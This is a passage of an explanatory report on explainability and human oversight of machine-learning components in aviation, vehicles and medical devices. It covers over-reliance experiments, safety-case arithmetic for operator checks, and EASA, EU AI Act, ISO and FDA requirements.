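One reason is that people take an explanation as a sign of competence, whatever it contains. Bansal and colleagues cite psychological research in which explanations made listeners agree even when the explanations were wrong. In their own study, 138 of participants' 409 written accounts of how they had used the AI mentioned its explanations, but only 17 described using them to check its reasoning. Another 29 described using the highlighted words to read faster, which could make an error harder to spot.

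Mishra and colleagues found a similar effect with 240 people who judged the prices of used cars. The AI assessed the photographs and the technical details separately, then combined the two assessments. Some people saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two assessments. The researchers selected the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed.

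Seeing that the assessments agreed made people more likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong, but seeing that they disagreed made no difference to people's decisions. Written explanations also made people more likely to follow the AI. This raised their accuracy because the AI was usually right, but the explanations didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

The participants had some reason to trust agreement between two sources, because outside the laboratory it is often a sign that both are right. The experiment deliberately removed that connection, but agreement can also mislead in a real system. If fog degrades a car's camera and its laser scanner together, both may show an empty road when there is an obstacle ahead, and a display of their agreement would falsely reassure the driver.

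Another reason is that people have limited time and attention. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula's details distracted people from the apartment's odd mix of rooms. MAHALO's guidelines warn that controllers under time pressure generally want a workable solution and may not want to spend effort understanding it.

Operators may also have no independent way to check the advice. If a clinician can't tell from an X-ray whether a patient has pneumonia, a map of the regions that most influenced the model's output won't show whether the model is right. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people's reliance depended more on whether they could verify a claim themselves than on whether they got an explanation.

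### Thinking first

If people accept advice because it saves them from thinking, a designer can make them think before they see the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three ways of doing this. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. Others saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, and another group had no AI.

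The AI was simulated, and in a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. The table gives the share of people who nonetheless picked the right ingredient to remove, based on 199 participants:

| Condition | All questions | Questions on which the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Suggestion and explanation after a prompt to think | 57% | 27% |

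Both versions of the AI were equally good by the measure in the first column. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately found the right ingredient about a sixth as often as people with no AI. Making them think first made up a little under half of that drop, and cut the share who followed the wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%.

The experiment had no group that saw suggestions without explanations, so it can't show how much of the harm the explanations caused. But it shows that people can miss a mistake even when it is easy to check. The explanation listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised, and most people didn't notice that the most important one was missing from the list, though anyone could have found this by comparing the list with the photograph.

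Participants also rated the versions that made them think first as more complex than the one that gave its suggestion immediately. People who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its wrong suggestions, so a designer who chose a version by its trust ratings could easily choose the more dangerous one. A radiologist might be able to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, but an air traffic controller with two aircraft converging can't wait 30 seconds for a suggestion.

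The apartment experiments also provide some support for the idea. In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model. Those who could see the formula then corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. The researchers think people had already noticed the unusual apartments by then.

### Pointing to the problem

In their fourth experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added a short note that pointed out when an apartment had an unusual layout. With the note, seeing the formula was no longer a disadvantage. People who could see it corrected its estimates about as well as those who couldn't.

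A note like this showed people where to look, unlike the formula, which described how the model worked. In a real system, an anomaly detector like SMIRK's could provide the same kind of warning, but it would still miss errors on inputs that look ordinary.

Bansal and colleagues tried adjusting the explanation to the AI's confidence. People always saw an explanation for the AI's answer, and when its confidence was low, they also saw one for the alternative. As intended, they then agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but their decisions didn't become significantly more accurate.

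Explanations seem most promising when they make an answer quicker to check. Suppose one recommendation in 100 is wrong and checking each takes 30 seconds. The operator then spends 50 minutes checking for every error found, and most people will stop bothering. If a display cuts each check to three seconds, the time per error falls to five minutes. A predicted path drawn on the radar screen can speed up checking because the controller can compare it with the positions of the aircraft, but a chart of feature scores can't, because the controller has no independent record of what the scores should be.

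Operators are also well placed to catch errors when they have information that the component lacks. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists several ways an air traffic tool can fail, such as lacking information that the controller has or creating a new conflict while solving another. An explanation that lists the information the tool used could help with missing information, because a controller who has just heard about a storm from a pilot could see that it isn't on the list. For new conflicts, an ordinary program that recalculates the distances is likely to be faster and more reliable than a person.

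### From the experiment to the control room

Most of these studies used simple tasks, and many participants were members of the public with a few minutes' practice and little at stake. Controllers have years of training and are responsible for real aircraft. Their expertise should help, as expertise did in the bird study, but the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment were experts too. That experiment was an online survey, and a doctor at the bedside could have examined the patient again or asked a colleague, so the 11-point drop is not a reliable forecast for a hospital.

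The explanations may also have been poor. Heat maps and highlighted words are crude, and newer systems can give reasons in fluent prose. To test whether better explanations would help, Bansal and colleagues had experts write some of them. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants rated the AI as useful when it came with expert explanations, compared with 57% when it gave only its confidence, but the expert explanations did not make participants' decisions significantly more accurate. Fluent reasons from a language model might be more informative than a heat map, but they might also be more persuasive when wrong.

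The experiments are probably too optimistic, because the AI was wrong often enough for participants to learn to be careful. It was wrong in 16% of the reviews in Bansal's study and in 25% of the questions about meals and cars. A component in an aircraft might be wrong once in 10,000 outputs, so an operator could work for months without seeing an error. People are worst at watching for faults when faults are rare, as the crash in Tempe illustrated.

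### How much credit can a safety case take?

Safety cases often include a claim that a person will catch the component's errors. People in the industry are comfortable with this arrangement. Sanchez Hernandez and colleagues surveyed 34 air traffic experts, and over a third chose a system that starts and completes a sequence by itself while a person watches and can interrupt, making it the most popular option for carrying out actions. A person in this role has a safety function, which engineers should measure in the same way as any other safeguard.

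Let p be the probability that an output is wrong and c the share of wrong outputs that the operator catches and corrects. Operators also do harm by overriding good outputs, so let f be the share of right outputs that they replace with something dangerous. The probability of a dangerous result is then:

p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f

Suppose the component is wrong once in 1,000 times and the operator catches half of its errors. Let f be the fraction of good outputs that the operator replaces with dangerous ones. If f is one in 1,000, the total error rate is about 1.5 in 1,000, worse than with no operator. The operator's check improves safety only if f is below about one in 2,000. Many overrides are harmless, such as turning an aircraft left instead of right when both turns are safe, and f should not include them.

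The value of c can't be estimated from how well operators perform without the component. In the meal experiment, on questions the AI got wrong, people working alone found the right ingredient 49% of the time, but only 8% of the time after seeing the AI's suggestion and explanation. A safety case that used the 49% figure would have overstated the protection by a factor of about six.

Engineers also need to estimate c by testing operators on errors that the component really makes, rather than errors invented for convenience. A detector tends to miss pedestrians who are half hidden or in fog, and a driver will find many of the same people hard to see. If the operator catches 90% of easy errors but most of the component's errors are difficult, the true value of c could be far lower.

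A convincing trial would put trained operators in a realistic simulator, with their normal workload and the final version of the display, and include unannounced wrong outputs. If the operators caught 30 out of 30 independent errors, the 3/n rule would support the claim that they miss at most about 10%. The trial should spread the errors over many operators, since 30 successes by one careful controller would be weak evidence about the others.

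A test of whether explanations contribute anything should include some operators who work without them. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a further control, in which clinicians received explanations of insulin doses without being told that the features and their scores had been shuffled. If operators respond to shuffled explanations in the same way as to real ones, they are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

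Even this trial would overestimate c, because engineers would have to make errors more frequent than in service, and frequent errors keep operators alert. At a service rate of one error in 1,000 outputs, operators would have to handle about 30,000 outputs to meet 30 errors. Planting occasional errors in routine simulator training over several years would give a more realistic figure, but only after the system has entered service.

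Until someone has measured c, the cautious assumption is that it is zero, so the component and its automatic safeguards have to meet the safety target without the operator's help. A safety case can reasonably claim a higher value for a specific error, such as recommending a closed runway, if operators can recognise the error from independent information and have time to correct it. The safety case should then state how much time they need and where the information comes from, so that an assessor can check both. If only the component's own explanation could alert the operator, the experiments so far give little reason to assume that c is above zero.

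## What do regulators and standards require?

Developers usually have to satisfy a regulator before a learned component enters service, but few regulators have binding rules about explanations yet. As of December 2026, the European Union's AI Act is law, but its main duties for safety-critical systems don't apply until December 2027 or August 2028. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance and proposed rules. The international standards for road vehicles are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has issued non-binding principles on transparency.

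Older rules also cover learned components, but unevenly. According to EASA, the certification specifications for large aeroplanes already require a flight deck that helps the crew avoid errors and manage the ones they make. The European rules for air traffic management require a safety assessment of any change, including changes to what people do, but they contain no human factors requirements for equipment design. A display of a network's advice therefore has to meet a usability standard in a cockpit that it doesn't have to meet in a control centre.

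### Who needs an explanation, and of what?

Besides its objectives on explanations for operators, EASA's 2024 concept paper has nine others, EXP-01 to EXP-09, that concern the people who build, approve and investigate a system. EASA describes the paper as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. However, EASA may refer to these objectives in the documents that set the terms of a particular certification project, so a developer who ignores them may have to deal with them during approval.

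The first three objectives are about explanations themselves:

- **EXP-01:** List everyone other than end users who needs explanations, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise. EASA expects the list to include engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators.
- **EXP-02:** Describe what each group needs. At a minimum, explanations should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help to detect any bias left in the trained model, and support the claim that it has no unintended behaviours.
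- **EXP-03:** Document the methods that meet those needs, for the whole model, for single outputs or for both.

For a camera system that detects debris on a runway, engineers might need an explanation of the whole model to learn whether the network responds to wet patches. An investigator might need an explanation of one output to learn why the network missed a particular piece of metal.

For image networks, EASA suggests methods such as finding the inputs that most strongly activate a part of the network and producing saliency maps for single outputs. EASA calls this list illustrative.

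The absence of unintended behaviours is by far the hardest of the three goals to support, because no number of sensible explanations can rule out a strange response to some other condition, such as snow. EASA doesn't expect explanations alone to support this claim. It treats learning assurance, its term for evidence about the data, training and testing, as a prerequisite, and considers explainability impractical without it. It also accepts that learning assurance may not make the inner design of a neural network transparent enough.

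EASA expects the amount of explanation for engineers and investigators to depend mainly on how critical the system is, whereas for operators it depends mainly on how much authority the system has. A tool that only gives advice could therefore need very thorough development explanations if bad advice could cause an accident.

### Monitoring without reasons

The next five objectives concern the system in service. EASA files them under explainability, but none of them produces a reason for an output:

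| Objective | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-04 | Indicate the level of confidence in each output, based on measurements or an estimate of uncertainty |
| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs are within the operating domain, in both range and distribution |
| EXP-06 | Monitor whether outputs are within the specified performance limits |
| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence is within the specified level |
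| EXP-08 | Provide the results of this monitoring for recording |

The mention of distribution in EXP-05 is important. If a network's training data cover air temperatures from −60 °C to 40 °C and altitudes up to 40,000 feet, a reading of 30 °C at 39,000 feet is within both ranges. But air at that altitude is never that warm, and the most likely cause is a broken sensor. A monitor that checks each range separately would accept the reading, while one that checks how the inputs vary together should reject it.

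EXP-06 is easy to meet for some components and almost impossible for others. If a network predicts when an aircraft will land, the actual landing time is known a few minutes later, so the system can keep a running average of its errors. A pedestrian detector never receives the correct answer to compare with its output. A monitor can reject implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian in mid-air, but it can't count the people the detector missed.

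These objectives may protect more people than the first three because a monitor, unlike a saliency map in a development report, can trigger a safe response during operation. Engineers can also measure how many errors a monitor catches. But a network can give a wrong output with high confidence on an input that looks ordinary, and then none of the monitors will detect the error.

### What must survive an accident?

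EXP-09 requires a means of recording, and later retrieving, the data needed to explain the system's behaviour and its interactions with the end user. EASA distinguishes three uses for the recordings:

| Use | Who uses the data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring safe use | The organisation that operates the system | An airline checks how its crews use the system |
| Continuous safety assessment | The developer or other applicant for approval | Engineers check whether inputs have drifted away from the assumed operating domain |
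| Accident or incident investigation | The official safety investigators | Investigators reconstruct the events before a crash |

For the first two uses, the data should be good enough to detect each departure from expected behaviour and determine its nature, time and severity. They should also show the sequence of inputs and outputs during the departure and, as far as possible, before it. Neither use needs a crash-protected recorder.

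If an AI system is on board an aircraft, the memory that stores its recordings has to survive a crash and keep its data for a long time without power. Investigators also need a way to find the memory in the wreckage, tools to read it if it is damaged, and software that converts its contents into a form people can analyse. Recording should start automatically, no later than when the system starts, and continue for as long as the system operates. EASA notes that a separate recorder is often preferable to one inside the AI system.

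All this preserves the evidence for an explanation but does not provide one. For example, to find out why the software at Tempe kept changing its classification, investigators would have had to rerun it on the exact inputs and intervene.

Recording a camera's exact inputs takes a lot of storage, about 670 gigabytes an hour for uncompressed colour video at 1920 by 1080 pixels and 30 frames a second. Compressed video takes far less space, but compression alters the pixels slightly, so a sensitive network might give a different output from the one it gave before the accident. Developers could test for this in advance by running the network on both versions of the same video.

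### From concept paper to aviation rules

EASA began to turn this guidance into rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The notice contains what EASA calls detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation.

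This first proposal is a general framework, and a second has to connect it to the rules for each part of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that EASA planned the second proposal for 2026, and EASA confirmed the link to existing aviation regulations in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Until the rules are linked, the specifications are not part of the regulations that an aircraft or a control centre has to meet.

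EASA also released a proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. It is the last concept paper planned under the agency's current roadmap. In September, EASA listed both the November notice and the proposed Issue 03 among its recent work but did not mention a second notice. According to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, the phase that includes this rulemaking lasts until 2027. For now, Issue 02 remains the finished guidance, and a developer starting a project has to guess how much of it will become compulsory.

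### How the Digital Omnibus ended

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* proposed linking the start to the availability of technical standards, which were late. The Council and the European Parliament both rejected this and chose fixed dates (law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

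The European Union's final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as some decisions about jobs and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, listed in Annex I.

Annex I of the Act has two sections, which determine how the duties on logging, transparency and oversight apply to a product. Medical devices are in Section A, so these duties will apply directly to high-risk devices. Section B covers motor vehicles, railways and parts of aviation, and the omnibus moved machinery there too. Only a few articles of the Act apply to Section B products, and they don't include these duties. Lawmakers are supposed to add the requirements through the rules for each industry.

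Aviation law is linked fairly loosely to the high-risk requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the omnibus, reproduces a paragraph that the omnibus adds to seven articles of the main aviation law. Under that paragraph, the high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account" when the Commission adopts certain rules on AI safety components, which leaves room to adapt the requirements. The European Union went further for machinery, where the Commission must write the relevant requirements into the machinery law, with effect by August 2028.

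The omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A program that books hospital scans probably wouldn't count, but one that sets an insulin dose would, even if its maker described it as a convenience.

A developer that lawfully sells even one unit before the duties start can go on selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. However, providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For a learned component, whether the exemption continues will depend largely on whether retraining counts as a significant change of design. Retraining can alter every weight in a network while leaving its architecture and purpose the same.

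### Logs, instructions and oversight

Under *Article 12* of the amended EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs should help people identify risks and monitor the system after it goes on sale. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification systems. It doesn't specify whether a medical device's logs must include the inputs, whereas EASA's guidance for aviation does require inputs to be logged.

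Deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use a system, must keep its logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* summary. That may be too short for medicine, where doctors might not discover that a detector missed a small tumour until a year later. A hospital that wants to investigate such cases would need to keep the logs for longer.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs, even those that include inputs, outputs and model versions, miss failures in how people and the system work together, such as when nobody is sure whose job it is to check an output. Many serious failures are of this kind. In the hypothetical case of the controller who turned an aircraft too late, an ordinary log would show when the advice appeared and when the controller accepted it, but might not show that the screen gave no deadline.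 EASA's objective covers such failures better because it explicitly includes interactions with the end user.

The European Commission's *Article 13* text requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must come with instructions that state its purpose, its tested accuracy, and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks. In safety engineering terms, this is roughly the operating domain and the known triggering conditions. When appropriate, the instructions must also describe the data. The developers of a product like the ventilator network might have to disclose that all the patients in their data survived.

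Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the system's ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output" only "where applicable", so not every system has to explain its outputs. appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* lists explanation methods among the engineering practices that can help developers comply. A developer could argue that clearly stated limits, measured error rates and a confidence score are enough for a hospital to use the output appropriately.

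Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, the people who oversee a system must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly, taking into account the tools available for this
- decide not to use it, or override its output
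- interrupt it so that it stops in a safe state.

The second item shows that lawmakers knew about over-reliance, but awareness is a weak remedy because a clinician may know about this risk and still accept a wrong diagnosis. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that the clinician has to catch. It does require that people can oversee the system "effectively", which a strict regulator could interpret as requiring the developer to measure how effective that oversight is. EASA is more direct in its September paper, warning authorities that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

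### A right to an explanation, but not for most patients

The AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86* text, people have this right when a deployer makes a decision about them based on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

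This right covers only the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. Emergency patient triage is on the list, so a patient whom a hospital gives low priority might be able to use the right. A patient whose doctor relies on an AI medical device for a diagnosis generally couldn't, because such devices are in Annex I. The family of someone killed by an automated car couldn't use it either.

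Even where the Article 86 right to an explanation applies, it doesn't require an account of the network's internal computation. A hospital might comply by explaining that the system ranked the patient as low priority, that a nurse reviewed the ranking, and that the main reasons were normal blood pressure and breathing. If the network had responded to the patient's age instead, this explanation would be clear but wrong. Article 86 requires explanations to be "clear and meaningful" but doesn't provide a test of whether they match what the network computed.

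It is also uncertain when people can start using the right. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and the European Union didn't postpone Article 86. But it postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and without them it is hard to establish that the article covers a system. A court may have to decide whether the right has any practical effect before December 2027.

### Roads and functional safety

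Standards for road vehicles focus on evidence about hazards. ISO 21448:2022 requires developers to look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, evaluate the resulting risk and reduce it where necessary. This requires causal analysis, but not an explanation of each output. For example, if engineers can show that low sun makes a detector miss people, they can restrict its use or add a sensor without knowing which neurons are responsible.

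ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies similar thinking to AI. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO reviews after three years. Developers have to set safety requirements for the AI system and support them with an assurance argument. They can use explainability in that argument, along with other properties such as robustness, but they don't have to produce a particular kind of explanation. Priyadershi and colleagues pointed out that a ranked list of features is a poor match for the causal chain the document describes.

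ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, covers AI in safety functions across industries. As a technical report, it gives advice but sets no requirements. It discusses transparency and explainability among the properties that affect risk, and it divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess the first class with existing safety standards. The second needs additional methods, and no known methods are sufficient for the third. The lack of an explanation is therefore a problem to solve in some designs and a reason to keep AI out of the safety function in others. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to contain requirements.

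### Medical devices in the United States

In June 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. They define transparency as how well a developer communicates appropriate information about a device to the relevant audiences. That information includes the device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, logic. Explainability is a narrower term for how well people can understand an explanation of that logic.

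The phrase "when available" lets a developer follow the principles without explaining how a network reaches its outputs. The audiences include clinicians, patients and the people who buy or manage devices. In January 2025, the FDA followed the principles with draft guidance on what developers of AI devices should submit for approval, including how they plan to communicate with users.

US law gives explanations a more definite role in deciding which software counts as a medical device. Some software that makes recommendations to clinicians is exempt if, among other conditions, it lets them independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. The review condition is sensible, but experiments with heat maps and highlighted words suggest that clinicians who can review the basis for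 advice may still follow it when it is wrong.

### Three questions for each document

The documents differ on whether they call for explanations or only information, who should receive them, and whether anyone has to show that an explanation is correct.

| Document | Explanation or information? | For whom? | Must someone show that explanations are correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's development objectives (guidance) | Explanations, by methods the developer chooses | Engineers, authorities, investigators | The methods must meet the stated needs, but there is no set test |
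| EASA's operational objectives (guidance) | Explanations, depending on the system's authority | Pilots, controllers and other end users | Yes, but EASA suggests no method |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 (law, not yet applicable) | Information, with explanations where applicable | Deployers and the people who oversee the system | The instructions must be correct, but there is no test for explanations of outputs |
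| AI Act, Article 86 (law, start uncertain in practice) | An explanation of the decision and the system's role | People affected by certain decisions | There is no set test |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 (voluntary) | Evidence about hazards and their causes | Engineers and assessors | Only as far as the safety argument relies on them |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (advice) | Neither is compulsory | Engineers and assessors | No |
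| FDA principles (guidance) | Information, including the logic when available | Clinicians, patients and others | There is no set test |

The most demanding entry is EASA's requirement that explanations for end users be valid, and it is still only guidance.

### Correct by what test?

Developers can fairly object that they can't prove an explanation valid without an agreed test. Existing measures of faithfulness can produce opposite rankings, so if two developers submitted equally poor explanations, one could pass by choosing a more favourable measure.

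Regulators have known for years that explainability is a challenge in certifying machine learning. In 2021, Delseny and colleagues listed it as one of seven main challenges. Their reviewers included Guillaume Soudain of EASA, who later wrote the agency's 2024 concept paper.

In that paper, EASA responds that explainability is still a key area of research. It plans to add objectives and ways of meeting them once good practices emerge, as it expects they will. This answer is reasonable but incomplete. If EASA had made saliency maps compulsory in 2024, developers would now have to submit maps that can highlight a watermark whether or not the network uses it. Leaving the method open also lets developers propose better ones.

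But the research that EASA relies on most may not provide a test of whether an explanation is true. The concept paper names one project in particular, Machine Learning Application Approval, as a source of practical methods for meeting its objectives. According to EASA, that project dealt with how well models generalise, whether data are complete and representative, and robustness. All of these matter for safety, but none is such a test. An industry standard might eventually supply one, and EASA is following several groups that are writing standards.

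EU lawmakers answered a similar complaint about the AI Act by postponing its duties for high-risk systems, citing the late arrival of standards as a main reason. They also told the Commission to request standards that would let developers comply with the Act and the laws covering their products at the same time. But the new dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards are late again or don't include a test for explanations.

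In the meantime, developers can rely less on explanations. In its September paper, EASA suggests that AI tools used by approved aviation organisations may not need qualification, a formal demonstration that a tool is dependable, if their outputs are fully and independently verified. If an ordinary program checks every turn that a network recommends to an air traffic controller, the approval can rest largely on that program. This approach doesn't work for a pedestrian detector, because a program that could reliably verify its output would itself have to find pedestrians.
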